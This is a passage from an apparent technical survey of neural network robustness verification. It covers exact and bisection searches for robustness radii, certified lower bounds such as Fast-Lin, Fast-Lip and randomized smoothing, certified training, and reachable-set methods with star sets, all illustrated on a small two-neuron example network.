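| 3 | 0.625 | holds | [0.625, 0.75] |
| 4 | 0.6875 | holds | [0.6875, 0.75] |
| 5 | 0.719 | holds | [0.719, 0.75] |
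| 6 | 0.734 | holds | [0.734, 0.75] |
| 7 | 0.742 | holds | [0.742, 0.75] |

After seven calls the bracket is less than 0.01 wide. The number of calls is log₂(starting width / tolerance), rounded up, so a tolerance of 0.0001 would take 14 calls. If a counterexample lies closer than the radius under test, using its distance as the new upper end may save a call.

The number of calls grows slowly, but each call can take a long time. Successive calls search much of the same region, so a verifier that starts afresh each time repeats work. The last calls also tend to be the hardest because the margin shrinks near the true radius. At radius 0.742, the largest output is 1.484, only 0.016 below the limit. If the verifier runs out of time there, the bracket does not narrow.

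Strong and colleagues mention running several calls in parallel. Three verifiers testing the quarter points of the bracket would cut its width to a quarter in each round, so the example would need four rounds instead of seven. Bisection also works with any unmodified complete verifier, so users benefit immediately when yes-or-no verifiers improve.

### Minimising inside the search

Strong and colleagues wanted to avoid the repeated calls, so they built the minimisation into Marabou's own search and named the result MarabouOpt. For each case, Marabou normally checks whether the relaxed constraints have any solution. MarabouOpt looks for the relaxed solution nearest to the reference input, whose distance is a lower bound for the whole case. It then does one of three things:

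- If the bound is no lower than the best distance found so far, it discards the case.
- If the relaxed solution is a real run of the network, it is the nearest violation in that case, and its distance becomes the new best.
- Otherwise, it splits the case on another neuron.

Once every neuron in a case has a fixed state, the linear program is exact, so the search always ends.

How much this saves depends on the relaxation. Strong and colleagues describe one that requires h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, as the triangle does, but replaces the triangle's sloping upper line with a constant limit. On the small network, that relaxation alone gives a bound of 0 until both neurons are fixed. A search using it would therefore have to visit all four patterns, whereas a search using the triangle can close one case early.

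### How the exact methods compare

Strong and colleagues compared MIPVerify, MarabouOpt and bisection with ordinary Marabou. Each query ran on one processor with a two-hour limit, and bisection stopped when the bracket was narrower than 0.0001. Two of the four sets of queries asked for smallest perturbations:

- **Digit classifiers.** Four networks with 10 or 20 layers and at most 800 ReLUs, 50 images each. The tools looked for the smallest ℓ∞ change, up to 0.05, that produced a chosen wrong label.
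- **ACAS Xu.** All 45 collision avoidance networks, with the change measured in one of the five inputs at a time.

The other two sets asked for the largest output over a fixed input set. One used ACAS Xu again, and the other used TinyTaxiNet, a family of networks with up to 128 ReLUs that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. The entries show the number of queries solved and the mean time per solved query:

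| Queries | MIPVerify | Bisection | MarabouOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation, digits (200) | 61; 1,625 s | 29; 1,838 s | 14; 944 s |
| Smallest perturbation, ACAS Xu (225) | 138; 2,178 s | 123; 4,103 s | 174; 1,301 s |
| Largest output, TinyTaxiNet (180) | 180; 18 s | 120; 169 s | 126; 49 s |
| Largest output, ACAS Xu (180) | 90; 13 s | 82; 1,310 s | 97; 638 s |

Each tool's mean covers different queries, so a tool can have a low mean because it solved only the easy ones. No method was best throughout. MIPVerify solved 86 queries that neither of the other tools solved, and MarabouOpt solved 36 such queries. Building the minimisation into the search beat bisection on three of the four sets, but bisection solved twice as many queries on the digit classifiers. Strong and colleagues call this last result surprising and do not explain it.

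Even the best tool solved fewer than a third of the digit queries, on networks much smaller than the one MIPVerify had handled at 3.5 seconds per image. The smaller networks were deeper and had not been trained for robustness, which had left few unstable neurons in the larger one. Their queries also required finding the distance to the nearest adversarial example, rather than only checking within a fixed radius.

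The experiments predate current verifiers, and Marabou itself now computes tighter bounds. The results are therefore better evidence of how the methods compare than of what is feasible today.

The distances varied widely. On one digit classifier, a change of 0.001 per pixel was enough to give one image a chosen wrong label, while another image needed at least 0.048. The radius for a single image is therefore a poor measure of the whole network's robustness.

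Strong and colleagues also compared exact answers with attacks on the largest-output queries. L-BFGS, a general gradient-based optimisation method, came closest to the true maximum, but all the attacks sometimes fell well short. The median attack took between 0.13 and 0.35 seconds. They suggest that an attack is often close enough when the user does not need a guarantee. Their comparison did not cover smallest perturbations, so the PGD results above are the best evidence here on how attacks perform near the robustness radius.

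### Searching a single linear region

A much faster method does not guarantee that the perturbation it finds is the smallest. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, consider only inputs with the same activation pattern as the reference input. The network is affine on these inputs, so a linear program with no binary variables can find the nearest misclassified one. To save time, their solver starts with a few of the constraints and adds others only when a solution violates them, which is why Liu and colleagues list the method as iterative linear programming.

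Bastani and colleagues call the approach convex restriction. It searches only part of the input space, so the minimum it finds can be too high, whereas the minimum of a relaxation can be too low. Any input it finds is misclassified, so the distance to that input is a valid upper bound on the radius, but a closer misclassified input may lie in another region. To save time, the method also considers only the class with the second-highest score, although a different class may be closer.

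In the small network, both neurons are inactive at the reference input (−0.5, 0). The output is 0 throughout the region where both are inactive, so the linear program has no solution and the method finds no violation at any distance, although the true ℓ∞ radius is 1. The method fails in the same way for every reference input in that region. For reference inputs elsewhere, it happens to give the exact ℓ∞ radius for this network.

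Bastani and colleagues used these estimates to compute two statistics for a whole classifier. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose radius is at most a chosen threshold, and adversarial severity is the average radius among those inputs. MIPVerify's 4.38% is an exact adversarial frequency at threshold 0.1. Using upper bounds instead of exact radii can underestimate the frequency but cannot overestimate it.

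Their experiments also showed that judging a network by a single attack can be misleading. They retrained a digit classifier on adversarial examples found with L-BFGS. The new network was more robust than the original when measured with L-BFGS, but not when measured with the linear program. Retraining on examples from the linear program improved robustness on both measures.

### How the norm changes the problem

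The norm affects both the form of the program and its answer. For ℓ∞, one extra variable ε bounds every coordinate's change, as in the program above. For ℓ1, each coordinate has its own variable that is at least as large as the change in either direction, and the solver minimises their sum. Both programs stay linear. For ℓ2, the solver minimises the sum of squared changes, which requires a mixed-integer quadratic program.

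A fourth measure, usually written ℓ0, counts how many inputs change and ignores by how much. From (−0.5, 0), the distance to the nearest violation of "y stays below 1.5" in each pattern is:

| Pattern | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Exactly one active | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Both inactive | none | none | none | none |

Under ℓ∞, the nearest violation, such as (0.5, 1), has one active neuron, while under the other measures it is (0.75, 0), where both neurons are active. A solver therefore cannot restrict its search under one norm to the activation pattern of the nearest violation under another.

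Measuring a perturbation by the number of pixels it changes makes the problem combinatorial. The allowed images do not form a convex set, because the midpoint between two images that each change a different pixel has two changed pixels. The verifier also has to account for every choice of pixels, and there are about 2.4 trillion choices for a 28 × 28 image and a budget of five pixels.

The verifier *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids checking every set of pixels one by one by using linear bounds, in which each pixel contributes separately. Suppose that changing pixels A, B, C and D can raise a bound by at most 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With a budget of two pixels, the largest possible rise is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, which the verifier can calculate without listing the six pairs. If 1.4 is too high to prove the property, FocusBranch divides the problem into cases, each of which limits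 how many changes can fall outside a chosen set of pixels. For example, if at most one change can fall outside {C, D}, the largest rise is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. Together, the cases cover every choice of pixels. When a case has narrowed to a specific set of pixels and the bound still cannot prove the property, a mixed-integer solver decides it.

Deng and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers on a machine with four graphics processors, with a limit of 30 minutes per query for all but one network. They first removed images for which they already knew an adversarial example within the budget. FocusBranch proved 99.8% of the remaining queries for three pixels, 98.8% for four, 86.6% for five and 57% for six. For five pixels, it proved 641 of 740 queries, compared with 375 for the best earlier tool. A mixed-integer solver given the whole problem, with the ReLU encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, proved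 no queries on the convolutional networks.

Part of FocusBranch's advantage comes from using the hardware better. When Deng and colleagues turned off all parallel processing and used one graphics processor, FocusBranch still proved more queries than the earlier tool on fully connected networks (292 against 197), but slightly fewer on convolutional networks (140 against 155).

FocusBranch checks whether changing at most a fixed number of pixels can alter the label. Because that number is an integer, two results can determine the exact minimum. If the tool proves that no change of up to four pixels alters the label and then finds a five-pixel change that does, the smallest harmful change is five pixels. Deng and colleagues show several images with such a pair of results.

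Binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only a few discrete values, can also be verified with integer programs. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) maximises the amount by which a wrong class's score exceeds the correct one's within a norm ball, then uses bisection to find the largest ball it can verify. A single program that chooses among all nine wrong digits took between a sixth and a third as long as nine separate programs.

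They also measured how much longer it takes to find the exact optimum. On 445 problems, their best method typically took 25.5 seconds when it stopped once the sign of the lead had determined the verdict, and 36.7 seconds when it continued to the exact maximum. The number of problems solved fell from 431 to 406. The solver maximised the lead at a fixed radius in these runs, so the figures do not measure the time needed to minimise the distance.

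To compare norms, they took ten images and a network with three hidden layers. The table gives the average largest radius that the solver could verify with the basic program and with extra constraints that Kim and Luedtke derive layer by layer:

| Norm | Basic program | With extra constraints |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 6.35 | 7.35 |
| ℓ2 | 0.051 | 0.312 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.026 | 0.032 |

Each run had a one-hour limit, and a run that did not finish usually counted as a failure. The figures are therefore certified radii, and the true radii may be larger. They almost certainly are for the basic ℓ2 program. For images with 784 pixels, the ℓ1 distance is at most √784 = 28 times the ℓ2 distance. If the ten images were the same for each norm, the ℓ1 result of 6.35 guarantees an average ℓ2 radius of at least 6.35 / 28, or about 0.23, which is more than four times what the solver proved with the ℓ2 program. The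 low figure therefore reflects the difficulty of solving the quadratic program rather than a weakness of the network.

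## Proving a lower bound on the robustness radius

Computing the exact robustness radius takes too long for most networks, so practitioners usually settle for a certified radius as a lower bound and use an attack to find an upper bound. For the small network, with the origin as the reference input and "y stays below 1.5" as the rule, the true radius is 0.75. A certified radius of 0.5 and an attack that finds (0.8, 0.3) show that it lies between 0.5 and 0.8.

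When the upper and lower bounds are far apart, either the attack missed closer violations or the proof method was too weak, but we can't tell which from the bounds alone.

### Fast-Lin: a bound and a search

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced two methods for computing certified radii. The first, Fast-Lin, works as follows:

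1. Replace the last layer with a single output, the correct class's score minus one wrong class's score.
2. Choose a radius ε and compute limits l and u for every neuron, layer by layer.
3. Compute a lower bound on the output over the ball of radius ε.
4. If the bound is positive, try a larger radius. Otherwise, try a smaller one.
5. Stop at the desired precision, repeat for each wrong class, and keep the smallest result.

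This search resembles bisection with a complete verifier, but each step takes only polynomial time. It approaches the largest radius that the bound can prove, which may be well below the true robustness radius.

Fast-Lin gives an unstable neuron's upper and lower lines the same slope, so it can save time by computing both bounds with one set of matrix products.

On a box of radius ε around the origin, the small network's z1 and z2 lie in [−2ε, 2ε]. The upper line is h ≤ z/2 + ε, so

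y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2ε = x1 + 2ε ≤ 3ε.

This bound is below 1.5 for every ε below 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5. At ε = 0.6 the bound is 1.8 and the proof fails, although y never exceeds 1.2 there. Interval arithmetic gives the looser bound y ≤ 4ε, which certifies a radius of only 0.375.

### Fast-Lip: a limit on the rate of change

The second method starts from the margin g(x0) at the reference input. If g changes by at most L for each unit of distance, it stays positive up to a distance of g(x0)/L. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of g. If L is valid only inside a ball of radius ε, the certified radius is

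min(g(x0)/L, ε).

At the origin, the small network's margin is 1.5. The gradient of y is (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) or (0, 0), depending on the activation pattern. For ℓ∞ distances, the Lipschitz constant L is the largest sum of the absolute values of a gradient's entries, which is 2. The certified radius is therefore 1.5/2 = 0.75, which equals the true radius. Dividing the margin by L does not always give the exact radius, even when L is correct. At (−0.5, 0) it again gives 0.75, but the true ℓ∞ radius is 1 because y is constant near that input.

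Finding the exact constant of a large network can require checking exponentially many patterns. Multiplying the layers' norms gives an upper bound much faster. For ℓ∞, a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron. Both layers of the small network have norm 2, so the product is 4 and the certified radius falls to 0.375. The product is too high because h1 grows fastest in the direction (1, 1) and h2 in the direction (1, −1), and an input can't move in both directions at once.

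Fast-Lip gives a tighter estimate. It first uses Fast-Lin's limits to identify the neurons that are stable on the ball. It then finds the largest possible absolute value of each gradient entry separately, allowing each unstable neuron to be either active or inactive. On the small network, y's slope in x1 is between 0 and 2, and its slope in x2 is between −1 and 1. This gives L ≤ 2 + 1 = 3 and a certified radius of 0.5. The estimate is still too high because the slope in x1 is 2 only when both neurons are active, and the slope in x2 is then 0.

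| Method | Bound | Certified ℓ∞ radius from the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | y ≤ 4ε | 0.375 |
| Product of layer norms | L ≤ 4 | 0.375 |
| Fast-Lin | y ≤ 3ε | 0.5 |
| Fast-Lip | L ≤ 3 | 0.5 |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | L = 2 | 0.75 |

The radius that Fast-Lip certifies depends on the size of the ball. At (0.5, 0), the margin is 0.5. Both neurons stay active on the box of radius 0.25 around this point, so the gradient throughout the box is (2, 0) and the certified radius is 0.25, which is exact. On the box of radius 1, both neurons are unstable, so L rises to 3 and the certified radius drops to 0.17.

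### How close the certified radii come

Weng and colleagues tested these methods on 100 images per network, with a randomly chosen wrong label for each image. The table gives average ℓ∞ distances:

| Network | Layer norms | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Exact | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 20 | – | 0.0270 | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| Digits, 3 layers of 20 | – | 0.0142 | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
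| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0026 | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | – | 0.129 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00001 | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | – | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00000 | 0.00008 | 0.0013 | – | 0.0218 |

Reluplex computed exact distances for only the two smallest networks. On these, the attack's distance was 4% and 19% too high, while Fast-Lin certified 40% and 34% of the true distance. The attack's estimates were therefore closer, but an attack cannot prove that smaller perturbations are safe.

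Fast-Lin's certified radius is nearly four times smaller on the digit network with four layers of 1,024 neurons than on the one with two, but the attack finds adversarial examples at about the same distance in both. The certified radius therefore probably shrinks because the bounds are looser in deeper networks, rather than because the networks are less robust.

Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds per image on one processor core for the two-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer. A method based on linear programs took 20.8 seconds and certified a radius only 10% larger. Fast-Lip did best on shallow networks with ℓ1 distances. It certified a radius of 5.10 on the same network, compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin and 4.47 for the linear programs. For ℓ1, L is the largest gradient entry rather than a sum, so bounding the entries separately doesn't loosen the bound at that step.

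A certified radius can also show that a defence works. Adversarial training, for example, trains a network on examples found by an attack. On a three-layer digit network, it raised the average radius certified by Fast-Lin from 0.022 to 0.173. The retrained network is more robust, because attacks had broken the original at an average distance of 0.148, which is below the new certified average. Looser bounds on the original network could still explain part of the rise.

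### The hardness of approximating the radius

Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip have no guaranteed limit on how far the radius they certify, r, can fall below the true radius, r0. Weng and colleagues prove that, for ℓ1 distances, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio r0/r of (1 − o(1))·ln n on all ReLU networks with n neurons, unless P = NP. The term o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows, and P = NP would mean that every NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

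The proof uses the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets in a given collection that together contain every element. Earlier work had shown that this minimum number is hard to approximate to within about ln n for n elements. For d sets, the proof builds a network with d inputs between 0 and 1, one for each set. Its output is positive only if every element belongs to some set whose input exceeds 1 − 1/d. The shortest way to make the output positive from an all-zero input is to raise the inputs for the sets in a smallest cover. If that cover has t sets, the ℓ1 distance is t·(1 − 1/d), so a close estimate of the distance would give a close estimate of t. For example, with the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3}, t is 2 and the distance is 4/3.

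In the proof, n is the number of elements. The network also needs ReLUs to compute maxima and minima. If n instead counts all the network's neurons, the limit is still proportional to ln n, but the constant may be smaller. The theorem does not cover ℓ∞ or ℓ2. Like the NP-completeness result, it describes the worst case.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Fast-Lin and CROWN both relax one neuron at a time. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) identified the best result that any such method can reach. A linear program achieves it by using the triangle relaxation for every ReLU, with every l and u computed by further linear programs. Methods that solve the dual problem, an equivalent formulation with one variable per constraint, have the same limit. On the small network, the limit is a certified radius of 0.5,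 because y can reach 3ε under the triangle relaxation.

Salman and colleagues solved these linear programs for trained networks on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 processor-years. For ten images from each dataset, they compared the certified radii with the distances at which the PGD attack succeeded. The attack distances were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii on digit classifiers with normal or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times on digit classifiers trained with a relaxation in the loss. The full linear programs improved only slightly on a much faster approximate method.

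They also measured the gap at a fixed radius of 0.1, on digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. After adversarial training, the linear programs could not rule out errors on 62% of the test images. A mixed-integer solver reduced this to 34% and found actual errors on 16%. For the same architecture trained with the relaxation, the linear programs could not rule out errors on 17.2% of the images, close to the exact figure of 14.5%.

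Salman and colleagues suggested relaxing neurons jointly or splitting unstable ones, and current verifiers do both. On the small network, the joint inequality for the two neurons becomes y ≤ x1 + ε ≤ 2ε on a box of radius ε, which certifies the full 0.75. On larger networks, the improvement depends heavily on how the network was trained. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026) ran α,β-CROWN on seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifiers, allowing each colour value to change by up to 2/255 of its range. When the network was trained to be verifiable, 68.4% of the images withstood a standard suite of attacks, and the verifier proved 65.1% safe. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture withstood the attacks on 72.4% of the images, but the verifier proved none of the first ten safe within 1,000 seconds. Ten images are a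 small sample, but the result suggests much of the gap remains for networks not trained for verification.

### Certified accuracy at a fixed radius

Papers on robust training usually report certified accuracy instead of distances. This is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within a fixed radius alters the label. Each image requires one yes-or-no query instead of a search over the radius. Certified accuracy does not show how far beyond the radius the nearest adversarial example lies, or whether an image failed because it has a counterexample or because the verifier ran out of time.

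For the small network and the rule "y stays below 1.5", the reference inputs (0.5, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0) have ℓ∞ robustness radii of 0.25, 0.75 and 1. A complete verifier would certify all three at a fixed radius of 0.2, two at 0.5 and one at 0.8. The share of inputs certified at a fixed radius describes the network only at that radius.

Attacks give an upper limit here too. The true share of robust images lies between the certified accuracy and the share that withstands attack.

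### Training for certification

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including bounds in the loss. Interval training uses interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss in the ball around each image, then trains the network to reduce that bound. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on an example found by an attack, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

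Recent methods combine the two. Melis and colleagues call their version AD-CERT. They first train a "teacher" network adversarially, then train a "student" with the loss

(1 − α) · (mismatch with the teacher) + α · (interval loss).

The mismatch term compares the student's class probabilities on an attacked image with the teacher's on the original image. Melis and colleagues tried values of α from 0.0005 to 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. As α decreased, accuracy on unaltered images rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

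Training with interval bounds gives better certified accuracy than training with tighter linear relaxations, even though intervals are among the loosest bounds. Melis and colleagues cite one explanation, that tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth and therefore harder to minimise. A stronger verifier can check the network after training, so the certificates can be tighter than the training bounds.

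The table gives certified accuracy in percent for ℓ∞ changes, followed by accuracy on unaltered images. SortNet is a network with a built-in limit on its rate of change. The last column shows how many images withstood attack on the AD-CERT network.

| Dataset and radius | Interval training | SortNet | AD-CERT | AD-CERT under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.26; 98.87 | 98.14; 99.01 | 98.53; 99.25 | 98.55 |
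| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.80; 98.54 | 93.40; 98.46 | 93.98; 98.85 | 94.64 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99; 67.49 | 56.94; 67.72 | 65.08; 79.21 | 68.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28; 48.51 | 40.39; 54.84 | 35.84; 53.69 | 36.69 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82; 26.77 | 18.18; 25.69 | 28.19; 40.06 | 31.14 |

AD-CERT's certified accuracy is at most 3.3 percentage points below its accuracy under attack, so better verifiers could raise certified accuracy only slightly. The larger loss is in accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained teacher classified 73.6% of these images correctly and the student only 53.7%.

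Some of AD-CERT's leads over other recent methods are too small to matter much. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1, the best earlier method had already reached 98.52%, which left little room for improvement. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT leads the next ReLU network by 0.32 points, but its own score varies by almost as much between two comparisons in the same paper, from 35.84% to 35.60%.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

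Designers can also restrict each layer so that they know the network's Lipschitz constant before training begins. Massena and colleagues give the certificate for a correctly classified input. If the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓp norm, the robustness radius is at least

2^((1−p)/p) · (highest score − second-highest score) / L.

The factor in front is 1 for ℓ1, about 0.71 for ℓ2 and ½ for ℓ∞. Under ℓ∞, the highest score can fall by the full amount while the second-highest rises by as much, which halves the safe distance.

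Computing this certificate takes one run of the network and a division. Scaling down an ordinary network's output weights would not improve the certificate, because the lead between the scores shrinks by the same factor as L. The network has to be trained to keep large leads despite the limit on L.

SortNet has a Lipschitz constant of L = 1. If its highest score exceeds the second-highest by more than 16/255, then by the formula its predicted label cannot change within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 of the input. SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in the table at that radius, but a lower certified accuracy than AD-CERT in all the other rows.

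Massena and colleagues built networks of this kind that label every pixel of a street scene. They computed ℓ2 certificates for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds. These certificates are conservative because they allow for every output change of size up to L·ε, including changes that no allowed input produces.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing requires no analysis of the network's layers. It replaces the network f with a new predictor g, which runs f on many copies of the input with random noise added and combines the answers. For a classifier, g returns the class that f chooses most often. For a single numerical output, Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, define

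g(x) = the average of f(x + e),

where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Averaging limits how fast g can change, even if f changes abruptly. If the variance of f(x + e) is at most C, then g changes by less than t for any ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

R = σ · √(ln(1 + t²/C)).

For the small network at the origin with σ = 0.25, f is 0 but g is about 0.28, because noise can raise the output but never make it negative. To stay below 1.5, g can rise by at most 1.22. The variance of the output under noise is about 0.085, which gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.43. A tighter formula by Zhang and Frank, which also uses the gradient of g, raises the certified radius to 0.46. The true radius of g is about 0.75.

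These certificates apply to the smoothed classifier g, so they guarantee nothing to a user who deploys the original classifier f. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between robustness radius and behavior under smoothing with two classifiers. The first is correct close to an input but wrong on most of the surrounding ball. The second has a wrong answer much closer to the input but is correct on most of the ball. The first has the larger robustness radius, yet only the second classifies the input correctly after smoothing, because smoothing depends on how common wrong answers are, not on how near the closest one is.

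The certificate can also be wrong because of sampling error. Nobody can compute the average or the variance exactly for a large network, so the program estimates them from random samples. In Zhang and Frank's procedure, the user chooses a failure probability, such as 0.1%, which the program divides equally between its estimates of the variance and the gradient. The chance that sampling error makes the certificate invalid is then at most the chosen probability. A proof from a sound verifier has no sampling error, although rounding errors can affect both kinds of guarantee.

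Smoothing works with almost any architecture because it only needs to run the network, but it may need many runs. Massena and colleagues cite a smoothing method for labelling street scenes that used 153,600 noisy copies and took 1,204 seconds per image. They estimate that certification with their Lipschitz-constrained networks is about 600 times faster than a less demanding smoothing method, with comparable certificates.

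## Computing the set of reachable outputs

When only the input set X is fixed, a verifier has to describe every output the network gives on X, in a form that lets the user check rules afterwards. The usual method passes the whole set through the network one layer at a time. Weights and biases can stretch, rotate, flatten and shift the set, but they keep its flat sides flat. ReLU is harder to handle because it bends the set wherever a neuron's input changes sign.

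### Why the set must be tight in every direction

We need only the largest value of a quantity to bound it from above. Ruan and colleagues find this value by running the network at chosen points and using a Lipschitz constant to limit how far the output can rise between them. On the small network, take the line x2 = 0, where y changes by at most 2 per unit of x1. The output is 0 at x1 = −1 and 2 at x1 = 1, so in between it could reach at most 3, at x1 = 0.5. Running the network there gives 1, which lowers the limit to 2 along the whole line. This equals the largest output found, so the search can stop.

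A reachable set that will be used to check later rules can't be tailored to a single rule. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) criticizes mixed-integer programs that find each output's range separately, because the ranges together give a box that can be larger than the reachable set. If the small network returns h1 and h2, for example, its reachable set is a triangle, and the box has twice the area.

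Even knowing the exact maximum of the outputs in every direction gives only the convex hull of the reachable set, which is the smallest convex set that contains it. Let X be the line segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1). At least one of the two hidden neurons is 0 at each point of X, so the reachable set is an L-shape that runs from (1, 0) through (0, 0) to (0, 1). Its convex hull is the filled triangle with those three corners. If Y is convex, as it is for a classifier's rule, checking the hull gives the same result as checking the reachable set. The results can differ when a rule forbids a combination of outputs. For example, the rule "h1 and h2 are never both above 0.25" holds on the L-shape but fails on the hull, which contains (0.5, 0.5). The ACAS Xu rule that "clear of conflict" must not be the best advisory also forbids a combination of outputs.

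### How a ReLU cuts a polytope

ExactReach stores the exact reachable set as a list of polytopes, which are convex sets with flat sides. At each layer it divides every polytope according to the signs of the neurons' inputs, sets the negative coordinates to zero, and keeps the nonempty pieces.

On the small network, the weights turn the input square into a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). ReLU then cuts the diamond along both axes:

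| z1 | z2 | Corners of the piece | After ReLU | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) | the same triangle | [0, 2] |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, −2) | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) | [0, 2] |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) | [0, 2] |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (−2, 0), (0, −2) | the point (0, 0) | 0 |

Together the four results form the triangle, and adding the coordinates gives y in [0, 2].

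*Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023) represents each polytope by its corners. Cutting a polytope where a coordinate is zero adds a corner on each edge whose ends have opposite signs in that coordinate. In the paper's worked example, an edge from (−0.99, 1.45) to (1.60, 0.10) crosses z1 = 0 about 38% of the way along, at (0, 0.94). Cuts can also meet inside a polytope, as they do at the centre of the diamond, and the point where they meet becomes a corner of the surrounding pieces.

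The program can easily apply the weights to a set stored as corners, because it only has to multiply each corner by the matrix. Cuts are easy when the set is stored as inequalities, since each cut adds one more. The version of ExactReach that Liu and colleagues published stores inequalities, converts them to corners to apply the weights, and converts back. Converting becomes impractical in many dimensions, because even a box in 100 dimensions, which needs only 200 inequalities, has 2¹⁰⁰ corners.

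### Star sets

A star set makes both steps cheap. It has the form

{ c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm : P·α ≤ q },

where c is a centre, the vectors v are called generators, and the variables α must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The weights and biases change c and the generators but leave the inequalities alone. A cut does the opposite, adding an inequality on α. When a neuron is inactive, the program sets its coordinate to zero in c and in every generator.

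For the small network, α1 and α2 can simply be x1 and x2. The piece where h1 is active and h2 is inactive then has centre (0, 0), two generators that both equal (1, 0), and the inequalities

−1 ≤ α1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ α2 ≤ 1, α1 + α2 ≥ 0, α1 − α2 ≤ 0.

Its output is y = α1 + α2. Since the variables are still the original inputs, adding the inequality α1 + α2 ≥ 1.5 gives the inputs in this piece that violate the property y < 1.5. NNV, a verifier built on star sets, can collect these inputs from every piece to display all the counterexamples.

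The program checks whether a neuron's input changes sign on a star set by solving linear programs for its lowest and highest values. Solving these takes up much of the running time, and *NNV* (2020) describes versions of the algorithms that solve as few as possible. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), exact analysis with star sets was on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, and more than 70 times faster than the same group's earlier method with ordinary polyhedra. A method based on face lattices, which record how a polytope's corners, edges and faces fit together, was even faster.

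Star sets can also describe uncertainty in the network's weights. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) lets every weight in one layer of a digit classifier vary by up to 0.2% of that layer's weight range, which is about the error from rounding to 8 bits. NNV proved that the label stayed the same for 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method proved this for 13. But each uncertain weight adds a generator, so the linear programs quickly become large when layers are wide or several layers are uncertain.

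### How the number of pieces grows

A layer with k neurons can cut one polytope into as many as 2ᵏ pieces, and the next layer can cut each of those again. In the worst case, a network with v neurons produces 2ᵛ pieces, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network.

The number of inputs imposes a lower limit. In n dimensions, k flat cuts make at most

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, n)

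pieces, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i cuts out of k. The first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons and there are five inputs, so it makes at most about 2.4 million pieces rather than 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A small input box usually meets far fewer cuts. This is why exact sets are feasible for some controllers with few inputs and hopeless for most image classifiers.

The pieces are independent, so a program can process them in parallel. Alternatively, a hybrid zonotope can represent all the pieces in one object. Some of its variables can only be −1 or 1, and each setting of these variables describes one piece. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) uses hybrid zonotopes to represent exact non-convex reachable sets for networks of up to 240 neurons. Checking whether such a set touches an unsafe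 region requires solving a mixed-integer program, which still has to account for the different settings of these variables.

### Replacing the pieces with one larger set

Over-approximation limits the number of sets. AI2 cuts a set at each layer as ExactReach does, then joins the pieces into one larger set of the same type before it continues. Joining the pieces into a polytope adds no unreachable points on the small network, where they already form a triangle, but it would turn the L-shape into its convex hull, which includes points outside the L.

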